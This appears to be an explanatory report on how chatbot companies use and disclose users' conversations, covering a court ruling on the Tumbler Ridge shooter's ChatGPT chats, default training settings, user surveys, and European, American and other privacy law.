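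On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She held that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access, and that sealing everything was especially inappropriate when the press had already published many of the exchanges. She ordered the conversations released on 8 December, except those about making weapons and explosives, for which the parties must propose narrow sealing.

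The decision concerns documents already in a court file, so it doesn't widen what police or opposing parties can obtain. It also depends on unusual facts. The user was dead, nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the chats, and the province opposed sealing them. A living user who objected would have a stronger case.

OpenAI relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts when online services may disclose their users' messages, and Corley found that it had failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT. The finding concerns OpenAI's argument in one case, and another company might argue the point better. But if the Act does not cover chatbots, chatbot users lack a protection that email users have had since 1986.

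### A privilege for conversations with AI

On the day OpenAI told users about the preservation order, Altman proposed that conversations with chatbots have their own legal privilege, writing that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". The argument for this is that people already confide in these services as they would in a professional, and some of them, like R.K.C., are children who don't realise that a court might read what they type.

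The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, objects that recognised privileges rest on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Chatbots have no licence and face no professional discipline. Laura Abelson, who teaches evidence law at Southern Methodist University, told the Post that courts are very unlikely to recognise a privilege for chatbot conversations while the field is unregulated, so legislators would probably have to create it.

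A privilege would also keep evidence from people with good reason to see it. The families in Tumbler Ridge need the chats to prove what ChatGPT told the killer. OpenAI, which fought to seal them, would have an interest in a rule that hid chats from people suing it. Careful drafting could limit this problem. Privilege normally belongs to the client, so a user or their estate could release the chats over the company's objection. The rule could also exclude communications that further a crime, as lawyers' privilege already does.

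Confidentiality is the hardest condition for providers to meet. Under the test Rakoff applied, people must have intended a communication to be confidential and kept it so. OpenAI trains on consumer ChatGPT chats by default and pays contractors to read some of them. A company that wanted courts to treat its chats like a doctor's notes would at least have to stop training on them by default.

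## How the choice is shown to users and what they understand

In response to the lawsuit over tracking code, OpenAI says it told users in its policies that it might disclose their prompts. A policy only informs people who find, read and understand it. Research on policies, interfaces and users suggests that most people who have a training setting don't know it exists.

### Twenty-eight documents from six companies

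In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined how much a careful reader could learn. The Stanford University team chose the American members of an industry safety group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include Grok.

For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to anything about the chatbot. They then opened an account and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings linked to, for a total of 28 documents. They sorted the passages by hand, using categories taken mostly from California's privacy law, and added new ones for matters the law doesn't mention, such as training data. A second team member checked each person's work.

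The best-known finding is that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. The evidence is strong for five, including Anthropic, whose August 2025 change the researchers added before publication. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova, about improving services "including AI models". Their results table marks Amazon as "Not Specified".

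The table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. The text says that every company appears to keep some chat data indefinitely. That is too broad, since Anthropic gives retention periods even for flagged chats.

The claim that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats rests on inference for three of them. Google's policy allowed training on data from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. The policies of Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not say how they treat teenagers' chats, and the researchers inferred that these companies use them like anyone else's. For OpenAI the inference looks right, because its parental controls now let a parent manage a teenager's training setting, which would be pointless if OpenAI never trained on teenagers' chats. For Amazon it is less certain, because the study's text says that Nova accepts 13-year-olds and its table says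 that it doesn't. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it didn't check ages at sign-up.

Several findings are now out of date:

| Subject | What the policies showed in May 2025 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's training default | Off unless the user opted in | On by default since autumn 2025 |
| Removing personal details from chats | Only Microsoft described removing specific items such as names and phone numbers | Anthropic and OpenAI now describe filters too |
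| People reading chats for training | Only Google and OpenAI mentioned it | Anthropic has confirmed that it does this |
| Personalisation in Claude | Not addressed | Memory is on by default for personal accounts |

The study's criticism of scattered disclosures has held up better. The researchers needed six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices. In nearly every case, they found practices in a help page or product notice that the main policy left out. None of the policies made clear whether or when the company separates a chat from its author. King and colleagues note that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the supporting pages. OpenAI disclosed its rule on rated conversations on one of these supporting pages.

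Some help pages were clearer than the policies and were one click from the chat. The researchers want the main policy to repeat everything, but they accept that longer policies won't solve the problem, because hardly anyone reads the existing ones.

### Anthropic's pop-up

A pop-up that blocks the screen reaches people who would never open a privacy policy. In August 2025, existing Claude users began to see a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", which contained a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude". The switch was already on, since MacRumors told readers to uncheck it if they wanted to keep their chats out of training. TechCrunch described a prominent black "Accept" button, with the switch below it in much smaller print.

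Anyone who pressed the button without touching the switch therefore agreed to the new terms, to training and to storage for up to five years. Refusing took more work because the user had to notice the switch, understand what it did, turn it off and then press the same button.

Because of the deadline, people faced the question when they had opened Claude to do something else, and clicking the big button was the quickest way to get back to their work.

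heise online's *Opt-out required* reports Anthropic's emphasis that people always keep control of the setting and can change it at any time. Wheeler, by contrast, placed the new arrangement among practices that have raised concerns about user agency. King and colleagues argue that training by default is at odds with the principle of consent, because few people understand what they are agreeing to. (A later section covers what European law requires.)

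The critics describe the design more accurately. Users did have a real choice, which took one tap, but the window counted anyone who hadn't noticed the question as having agreed. Two buttons of equal size, one to allow training and one to refuse it, would have met the same deadline and gotten an answer from everyone.

A **dark pattern** is an interface that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) summarises earlier studies of opt-out systems on other websites, which found obstacles to opting out and that accepting and refusing were not equally easy. In one study, a substantial share of opt-out requests failed, had unclear outcomes or took excessive extra steps.

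Mireshghallah and Li call chat services' opt-outs "deliberately complex and often ineffective". The opt-outs at OpenAI and Google are complex. Claude's is a single, simple switch, and the difficulty in 2025 came from how the window presented it. A menu alone cannot prove that complexity is deliberate.

### What a default is worth

King and colleagues expect that most users will not opt out unless a service clearly prompts them or makes it very easy. They cite *Nudge*, a 2008 book on how the presentation of a choice affects decisions, and did not test their prediction on chatbot users.

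Experiments on other choices had similar results. In online studies published in 2001 and 2002, the marketing researchers Bellman, Johnson and Lohse asked people whether a website could contact them about more health surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, compared with nearly all when they had to tick a box to say no. The default answer and the wording of the question each had a separate effect.

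Button placement also matters. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed cookie pop-ups to 40 people and found that moving the reject button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, and Anthropic kept its switch on the first screen, so this figure can't be applied to Claude. But it suggests that making refusal less prominent than acceptance could change many people's answers.

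Anthropic probably has the best evidence on how defaults affect whether users of chat services contribute their chats for training, because it ran the same kind of setting off by default and then, within months, on by default. It has not published the share of users who contributed chats before and after the change.

The wording of a switch is harder to judge. ChatGPT's settings labelled the training switch "Improve the model for everyone" and explained that training "makes ChatGPT better for you and everyone who uses it". King and colleagues read this as guilt-shaming, a known dark pattern that makes refusing feel selfish. They point out that OpenAI could have written just "improve the model".

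That is an interpretation, and they did not measure whether the phrase changes anyone's decision. It may matter more that the label mentions neither chats nor training, so people looking for privacy settings in the menu could miss it. Google's "Keep activity" has the same problem but doesn't appeal to conscience. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by showing some users the current label and others "Use my chats to train models", then comparing how many turn the setting off.

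### How many people know

Two British surveys give the clearest figures. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) covers 906 people who used chatbots at least weekly. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) covers 211 who used them at least monthly; one of its five authors works at Google. Kwesi and colleagues add figures for Americans who use chatbots for emotional support.

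The newest numbers come from DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, which promotes the company's own private chat service. The survey's sample of American adults includes people who don't use AI.

The questions below are paraphrased.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | 906 UK weekly users, June–July 2024 | Does the company use your inputs to build a better version? | Yes 35.8%, no 10.5%, don't know 53.8% |
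| Grosse and Ebert | Same | Can you opt out of that? | Yes 14.1%, no 9.4%, don't know 76.5% |
| Malki and colleagues | 211 UK monthly users | Did you already know that you could opt out of training? | Yes 28.9% |
| Malki and colleagues | Same | Have you opted out? | Yes 7.1% |
| Kwesi and colleagues | About 157 of 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support | Have you used a training opt-out in such conversations? | Yes 14% |
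| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults, June 2026 | Did you know that most chatbots train on chats by default? | No or unsure 53% |

Reported awareness of training varies a lot with how the question is asked. Grosse and Ebert asked people to state what their own chatbot's maker does, and about a third gave the answer that was right for ChatGPT, which 93% of them used. Malki and colleagues first explained what training is, then described a company training on chat histories and asked whether people had heard of this before, and three-quarters said yes. Recognising a practice is easier than stating it unprompted, so the gap between the two surveys does not show that awareness doubled.

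In both surveys, far fewer people knew about the opt-out than about training, and fewer still had used it. In the Malki survey, 15 people had, so the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. All three academic surveys in the table recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and 70% of the Malki sample had a university degree, so users as a whole may well know less.

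Surveys of intentions are a poor substitute for these counts, because people who say they are likely to check a setting may never do it. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 American users, recruited through social media, friends and colleagues, how likely they were to review or adjust their privacy settings after using a chatbot. Some were keen, others were indifferent or hesitant, and frequent users were the most willing. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues found a "stark disconnect" between what 300 American ChatGPT users worried about and what they did.

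### Why people who know leave it on

Lack of awareness only partly explains why users don't opt out. In the Malki survey, 61 people knew about the opt-out and no more than 15 had used it. If every user knew about it and behaved like those 61, about three-quarters would still be contributing their chats. This is a rough estimate, because people who already know about a setting may differ from those who would learn of it from a notice. Still, it suggests that publicizing the opt-out would have much less effect than changing the default.

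Some users may not mind their chats being used for training. Malki and colleagues gave British participants ten privacy scenarios, and training caused the least worry, with 74% unconcerned or slightly concerned. DuckDuckGo reports that 58% of its respondents felt uncomfortable about training, but its sample included people who avoid AI, who are likely to be warier of it than regular users. The company also presents the discomfort as what people feel once they learn about the practice, in an announcement that recommends its own product. The British figure is the better guide to what users feel, though it comes from a small sample in one country.

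Some users misunderstand what the training switch does. Malki and colleagues showed people a mock settings page and asked for the most likely effect of opting out. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that future chats would stay out of training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had learned, and 10% thought the company would continue training regardless. The mock switch was labelled "Chat history and training", as ChatGPT's once was, and combining the two may have encouraged the idea that opting out would remove old data.

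Almost half also expected that deleting their chats or account would remove what the model had learned from them, at once or within days. Someone who wrongly believes that opting out applies retroactively has no reason to opt out quickly, and may share a diagnosis now, assuming they can withdraw it later.

Distrust is the other obstacle. In a survey by Kwesi and colleagues, 59 of 354 people were resigned to the idea that no control gives real protection. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls, and the training opt-out ranked last for how protected it made people feel. Its odds of getting a higher rating were about a quarter of those for a button that deletes a conversation. Deletion was also far more familiar, and 46% of those asked about it had used it in an emotional conversation.

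Part of the reason is that many participants had not considered that a chatbot might train on their conversations until the researchers described a way to stop it, and some then doubted that the switch would work. Another 24 people understood the control but objected to the exchange itself, because their distress had commercial value and they were "giving out valuable data for free". Participants were reacting to an imaginary chatbot, and people in a real crisis may be less attentive. But if a prominent training switch makes a service feel less safe than one that doesn't mention training, companies have a commercial reason to keep the switch in a menu.

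## What the law requires of these settings

Where users live mostly determines how far a company may rely on them overlooking a setting. Europe has the strictest general rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

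### Consent or legitimate interests

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each thing it does with personal data. The two realistic grounds for training on chats are **consent** and **legitimate interests**. Consent requires a clear action by the user, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in a 2019 case against the online lottery company Planet49 that a box ticked in advance does not count. Legitimate interests let a company use data without asking, as long as its purpose is lawful, it needs the data for that purpose and the user's interests do not outweigh the company's.

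According to the list of legal grounds that Google published for European and British users in July 2026, it relies on its contract with the user when Gemini answers a question, and on legitimate interests when it uses the same chat to improve its models. It asks for consent before using audio and Gemini Live recordings to improve its services.

These legal grounds probably explain why the two switches have different defaults. The recordings switch starts off because consent requires an action from the user, while "Keep activity" can start on because relying on legitimate interests does not.

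The same distinction applies to Anthropic's 2025 pop-up. In the EU, a switch that was already on could not produce valid consent, so Anthropic could lawfully train on the chats of people who pressed the button without changing the switch only if its legitimate interests justified it.

### The balancing test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, explained in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) how to apply the legitimate interests test to AI. The test has three steps, and the company has to pass each one.

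1. **Purpose.** The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example, so Google should pass this step easily.
2. **Necessity.** The company must have no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose just as effectively. Google could train only on the chats of people who volunteer, as Anthropic largely did until 2025. Google can reply that volunteers would supply fewer chats and perhaps unusual ones.
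3. **Balance.** The user's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. This depends on how sensitive the data is, how much of it the company uses, what could go wrong and whether users would reasonably expect the use.

Google's difficulty is with the third step. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users expect it. In the British survey by Grosse and Ebert, only about a third of weekly chatbot users knew that the company used their inputs to build better versions of the chatbot. The EDPB also suggests asking whether using a person's data affects only the service that person receives or changes the service for everyone, as training does.

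The Court of Justice expressed a similar doubt in 2023, in a case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites and apps. It accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights when Facebook collected so much data and users could not reasonably expect it, particularly if the user was a child. Google's case is stronger than Facebook's was, because people who type into Gemini know that Google receives the text.

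A company can improve its legal position by adding safeguards that the law does not already require. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with invented ones, waiting a reasonable time between collecting chats and training on them, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins. Google's opt-out is conditional, because turning off "Keep activity" also stops Gemini from accessing a person's Gmail and documents.

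Tying features to training in this way is not clearly illegal. The GDPR's specific warning against making a service depend on unnecessary data use applies to consent, and Google does not rely on consent for typed chats. But tying features to training weakens the opt-out as a safeguard, which counts against Google in the balancing test. ChatGPT's switch comes closer to what the EDPB describes, though rating a reply can override it.

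### Chats about health

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company that relies on legitimate interests to process such data also needs the person's explicit consent or another narrow exception, such as the person having obviously made the information public.

A private chat about a new diagnosis fits none of the usual exceptions, and Google's list has no separate ground for training on such a chat. In its 2023 Facebook ruling, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies.

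Companies can argue that they aren't looking for health details, and they can try to filter out identifying ones. Filtering may reduce the harm, but the GDPR contains no general exception for sensitive data collected by accident. This is the weakest point in the legal case for training by default, and the EDPB's opinion does not analyse it.

### Rights to object, see and erase

When a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, users have a right to object. They must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Turning off a training switch is easier because it requires no reason.

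A formal objection can cover more than the switch does, however, including safety review and Google's creation of anonymised data, which no Gemini setting controls. Anonymising a chat is itself a use of personal data, and the EDPB confirms that regulators can intervene at that stage. Google accepts objections through its help centre and a menu below each Gemini reply. Google would probably claim compelling grounds for safety review, but would find it harder to do so for measuring how people use the product.

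Users can also ask for a copy of their data and an explanation of what the company does with it, and the company must normally respond within a month. They can demand erasure if they have successfully objected to the data's use or the company used it unlawfully. The company may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty.

Copies that a company has unlinked from the account are harder to erase. The company does not have to answer access or erasure requests if it can show that it cannot tell whose data it holds, unless the person supplies information that lets it match the data to them. Someone who kept the text of a deleted chat could therefore send it to the company and ask it to search for a match.

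### Storage limits and privacy by default

Under the GDPR's storage limitation rule, a company may keep identifiable data only for as long as its purpose requires. It must also tell users how long it keeps the data, or how it decides. Google meets this disclosure duty by stating that it keeps saved chats for 18 months and reviewed chats for three years, though it does not explain why it needs reviewed chats for that long. OpenAI gives no period for training copies, so it would have to show either that it describes its criteria somewhere or that the copies are truly anonymous.

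**Privacy by default** means that, unless the user chooses otherwise, a company may process only the data needed for each specific purpose. Critics of default training can argue that "Keep activity" should therefore be off by default, since Gemini still answers questions well when it is off and Google stores the chat for 72 hours.

Google could argue that improving its models is a specific purpose and that chats are necessary for it. The rule's wording allows this argument, because it limits the data a company may use for a purpose but does not say which purposes may be on by default. The EDPB left this question out of its 2024 opinion. The best-known fines under the rule concern making personal data public. In 2023, for example, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it had made teenagers' accounts public by default.

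### Whether a model is personal data

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board found that personal data can remain "absorbed" in an AI model's parameters, and that regulators must judge each model separately. Hamburg's data-protection regulator had argued that July that language models do not store personal data, because they contain only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The Board rejected this as a general rule. If it were always true, people's data-protection rights would not apply to a model once it was trained.

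A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person whose data the company used, that someone could extract their data directly from the model or that the model would reveal it in reply to a question, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, along with the time and cost involved. They should also consider what would happen if an outsider obtained the model itself, because a filter on ChatGPT's replies would not protect the data in that case.

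The company has to produce evidence for its claim. The evidence can cover which personal data it left out, whether it used differential privacy and how the model performed against known attacks. Passing those tests shows only that the model resists those particular attacks. If the company cannot document its claim, a regulator may find that it has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance.

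Experiments with fine-tuning show how demanding this standard is. Furukawa and Oprea, who had more access than ordinary users, recovered some people's email addresses from a fine-tuned Gemini model. A company that fine-tunes on chats cannot assume that its model is anonymous.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the training set. If partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole set or the model. The order must be proportionate, so a regulator would consider whether retraining could solve the problem.

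Without such an order, the rules for using the model depend on whether it still contains personal data. If it does, the unlawful training counts against the company when a regulator assesses its later use of the model. Another company that adopts the model must check where the data came from and cannot ignore a regulator's finding. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, although regulators can still punish the company for the training. The company might therefore keep selling a product built on chats it misused.

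### Italy's fine and what happened to it

Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. It banned the service from using Italians' data in March 2023, ten days after the bug that exposed chat titles, and lifted the ban the next month in return for changes. It fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and announced the decision in December. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the regulator's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". That breach accounted for €9 million of the fine, according to Constantin.

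The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to report the bug, informing people poorly, not checking users' ages and not running a publicity campaign that the regulator had ordered in 2023. As an additional penalty, it ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

OpenAI appealed to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled both the fine and the campaign order, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026), a notice by the law firm WSGR about its client's victory.

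The reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in one EU country deals chiefly with that country's regulator, which leads cases that affect people in several countries. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. Tribunale di Roma (2026) rejected this distinction, holding that a case still open when the office gains recognition must move to the new lead regulator. The Garante did not decide this case until November.

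The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the outcome exposes a structural weakness in European enforcement. A company can launch without a European office, then open one during an investigation and thereby move the case. The rule that allows this also has a good purpose, since without it a company could face up to 27 national regulators over the same conduct.

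PPC Land calls this the only GDPR fine imposed on a generative AI launch, but the Garante also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly for using personal data without a valid legal basis.

### Ireland, X and Meta

Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the most important regulator for chat services. It has tended to seek commitments from companies before they train models, and its best-known AI cases concern public posts, not private chats.

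In 2024, X began training Grok on European users' public posts through a setting that was on by default. The Commission took X to the Irish High Court in August. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent, which ended the case without a ruling on default training. That day, the Commission asked the EDPB for the opinion on AI models. It opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts in April 2025.

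In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train AI on European users' data at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission. It revived them the following spring with clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time to object. From 27 May 2025 it trained on adults' public posts and their conversations with Meta AI. The Commission let this go ahead and asked Meta to report later on how well its safeguards worked.

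A German consumer organisation sought an emergency injunction to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused it, finding after a preliminary review that legitimate interests could justify the training. This is the closest a European court has come to approving training by default. However, the court reasoned partly that users had themselves published any sensitive details in their posts, which is not true of someone who tells a chatbot about an illness.

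### Who must tell users that people read their chats

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on an organisation's duty to inform people when it passes on their data in coded form. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and sent them to the consultants Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Board argued that Deloitte could not identify anyone, but the Court held that this did not matter, because the duty applies when an organisation collects the data and depends on what that organisation knows.

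Constantin applies this to OpenAI's Project Lily and concludes that the company had to inform users when it collected their chats, whether or not its contractors could identify them. That looks right, but the GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients instead of each firm, and OpenAI's privacy policy mentions service providers. The ruling does not resolve the remaining dispute, which is whether the policy's wording told people clearly enough that strangers might read their conversations.

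### The proposed EU changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies can base AI training on legitimate interests. In April 2026 a draft by national governments explicitly opposed the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October the Council of the EU, which represents those governments, had agreed on a position that includes it.

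Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out the Council's version:

- Companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, but the balancing test still applies.
- Users keep the right to object, whichever legal ground a company uses for AI.
- Sensitive data may appear in training material only incidentally. A company that finds it must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.
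- Companies may refuse access requests more easily if these are unfounded or excessive.

The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that companies could use almost any personal data they hold, including chats from years ago, as long as the purpose involves AI. Noyb is correct that users already have the right to object, so listing it in the new article adds little for them. But if the balancing test remains, noyb goes too far when it calls such use automatically lawful.

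It also reports that Germany supported the change, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's reported objections were mainly about trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote does not show that it was defending chat users.

For typed chats, the new article would mostly confirm what Google and others already do. The exception for sensitive data would change more, because it would address the problem that chats about health pose for companies. But deleting a diagnosis when the company finds it protects people only if the company looks for it, and chats about illness are too common for a chat service to call them rare accidents.

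Trade unions are worried about the change to access requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a study by the European Trade Union Institute that concludes the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

None of this is law yet. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) found the European Parliament's political groups still far apart in October, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission would then have to agree on one text.

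### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. No federal statute gives adults the right to see their chats, have them deleted or keep them out of training, and none sets the default for a training setting. HIPAA, the health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their suppliers, so it does not normally protect a diagnosis that someone types into a personal ChatGPT account. A separate law protects children under 13.

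The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It cannot require a company to offer a training switch, but it can act if the switch does not do what the company promised.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company changes its terms and applies them to data it already holds. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher that had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented out data collected under the old promise. The settlement required the company to get customers' express agreement before making any such change. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to allow training on customers' data could break the same law.

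Anthropic's 2025 change avoided the clearest form of this problem because it announced the new terms and excluded finished chats. Its rule on resumed chats is more debatable, since one new message can make an old conversation eligible for training. OpenAI's rule on rated conversations appeared on a help page in 2026. If OpenAI was already training on these conversations, the page only disclosed an existing practice. If not, the change to the help page looks closer to the quiet revision the FTC warned about.

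The FTC's most powerful remedy is to make a company delete a model. It did this in 2021 to Everalbum, whose photo app turned on face recognition by default for most users although the company had indicated that it was optional. Everalbum had also kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. The FTC made the company delete the photos and the algorithms it had developed with them.

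In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. That penalty relied on the children's privacy law. When the users are adults, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can fine one for breaking a later order. Users cannot sue under the FTC's statute, so enforcement depends on the commissioners' priorities.

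### California

About twenty states have general privacy laws. The best known, the California Consumer Privacy Act, lets residents see and delete the personal information that larger companies hold about them, with exceptions for security, legal duties and some expected internal uses. Companies must disclose how long they intend to keep each type of information, or how they decide. Since January 2025, the Act's definition of personal information has included information held in AI systems that can output it, which is close to the EDPB's position.

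The Act's right to opt out covers only selling personal information and sharing it for advertising across different websites. A company that trains its own model on its users' chats is usually doing neither, so California does not give users a general right to refuse training. The right could matter more in a case like the one over ChatGPT's tracking code.

California also has rules against manipulative choice screens. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent, and the more private option must not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because Honda's website let people accept advertising cookies in one step but required two to refuse them.

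Anthropic's pop-up had a similar imbalance. But the rule applies only where the Act requires consent or gives a right to opt out. Whether the Act requires consent for training depends on whether users would reasonably expect their chats to be used that way.

### The UK and South Korea

The UK kept the main rules of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Google publishes the same list of legal grounds for both. Meta paused its plan to train on British users' public posts in June 2024 at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator. It went ahead that September with a simpler objection form. The regulator said that it had not approved the plan and that Meta was still responsible for complying with the law.

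South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission has dealt more directly with chats. In March 2024, after reviewing several AI companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, it recommended that they tell users clearly when people read their conversations. This was more than two years before the reports about Project Lily. In April 2025 it found that the Chinese service DeepSeek had trained on users' prompts without offering an opt-out, which DeepSeek added during the investigation.

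### Common practices and the rules that test them

"None known" means no known decision by a court or regulator on that practice in a chat service, as of December 2026.

| Practice | Rule that tests it | Is there a ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on typed chats by default | GDPR balancing test | None known on private chats; a Cologne court provisionally accepted training on public posts in 2025 |
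| Treating a switch that was already on as consent | GDPR consent; California's dark pattern rules | None known for chat services; the EU Court rejected pre-ticked boxes in 2019 |
| Training on chats about health without explicit consent | GDPR rules on sensitive data | None known for chat services; the EU Court ruled on mixed data in 2023 |
| Starting the training switch on | GDPR privacy by default | None known on training; Ireland fined TikTok over public accounts in 2023 |
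| Removing features when users opt out | GDPR balancing test | None known |
| Keeping training copies with no stated limit | GDPR storage limitation; California's disclosure rule | None known |
| Letting contractors read chats without clear notice | GDPR duty to inform | None known on chats; the EU Court ruled in 2025 that the duty applies at collection |
| Applying new terms to old data | FTC rules on unfair and deceptive practices | None known on chats; the FTC settled with Gateway Learning in 2004 |
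| Keeping a model built on unlawfully held data | GDPR powers of erasure; FTC orders | None known for chat services; the FTC made Everalbum delete its algorithms in 2021 |
| Offering no way to opt out of training | GDPR right to object; South Korean privacy law | Yes: South Korea's finding against DeepSeek in 2025 |

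## How a user can check that a setting works

A company that broke its promise about a privacy setting would do so on its own servers, which users and regulators can't easily inspect. Suppose the person with the new diagnosis has turned off ChatGPT's training setting and deleted the chat about the illness. They can check that the setting is still off, but they mostly have to take OpenAI's word that its systems obey it and that the deleted chat is gone. Some tools give users more evidence beyond the company's word than others do.

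| Tool | Is the switch still off? | Do the systems obey it? | Is a deleted chat gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings page | Yes, at that moment | No evidence | No evidence |
| Data export | Not reliably | No evidence | Only from the account |
| Formal access request | May reveal past changes | The company's written answer | The same, for copies linked to the account |
| Record of policy changes | No evidence | Only what the company promised | Only what the company promised |
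| Audit or certificate | No evidence | Only if the auditor tested it | Only if the auditor tested it |
| Planted number | No evidence | Only if the number turns up | No evidence |
| Remote attestation | Not needed | Strong evidence, where a service offers it | Strong evidence, if the software stores nothing |

### Settings pages, exports and access requests

The settings page has no history, so someone who finds the switch on can't tell when it changed. A user who keeps a dated screenshot showing the account's email address can compare it with the page later.

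Data stored in the browser can mislead users who try to check a privacy setting. In *Bug fix*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a business customer posting as tom21 found a flag called "isOptedOut" set to "false" in a browser cookie and feared that OpenAI was training on the account's chats. Mark G. explained that the flag only controls whether the site writes the user's name, email address and similar details into that cookie. He could tell from the site's browser code, which any visitor can read. Users can't read the code that selects chats for training, because it runs on OpenAI's servers.

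Recording a browser's traffic has the same limit. It can show a chat title being sent to Meta, as in the lawsuit over tracking code, but not what OpenAI does with a chat after receiving it.

Users can export their ChatGPT data from the same menu as the training switch, according to OpenAI's *What are the Data Controls settings?* In 2025 the export included the conversations in the user's history and a list of the replies they had rated. That list shows which conversations OpenAI may train on despite an opt-out. A deleted chat that is missing from the export has left the account, but OpenAI may still have a copy on its servers. During the legal hold of 2025, OpenAI kept deleted chats that no longer appeared in anyone's account.

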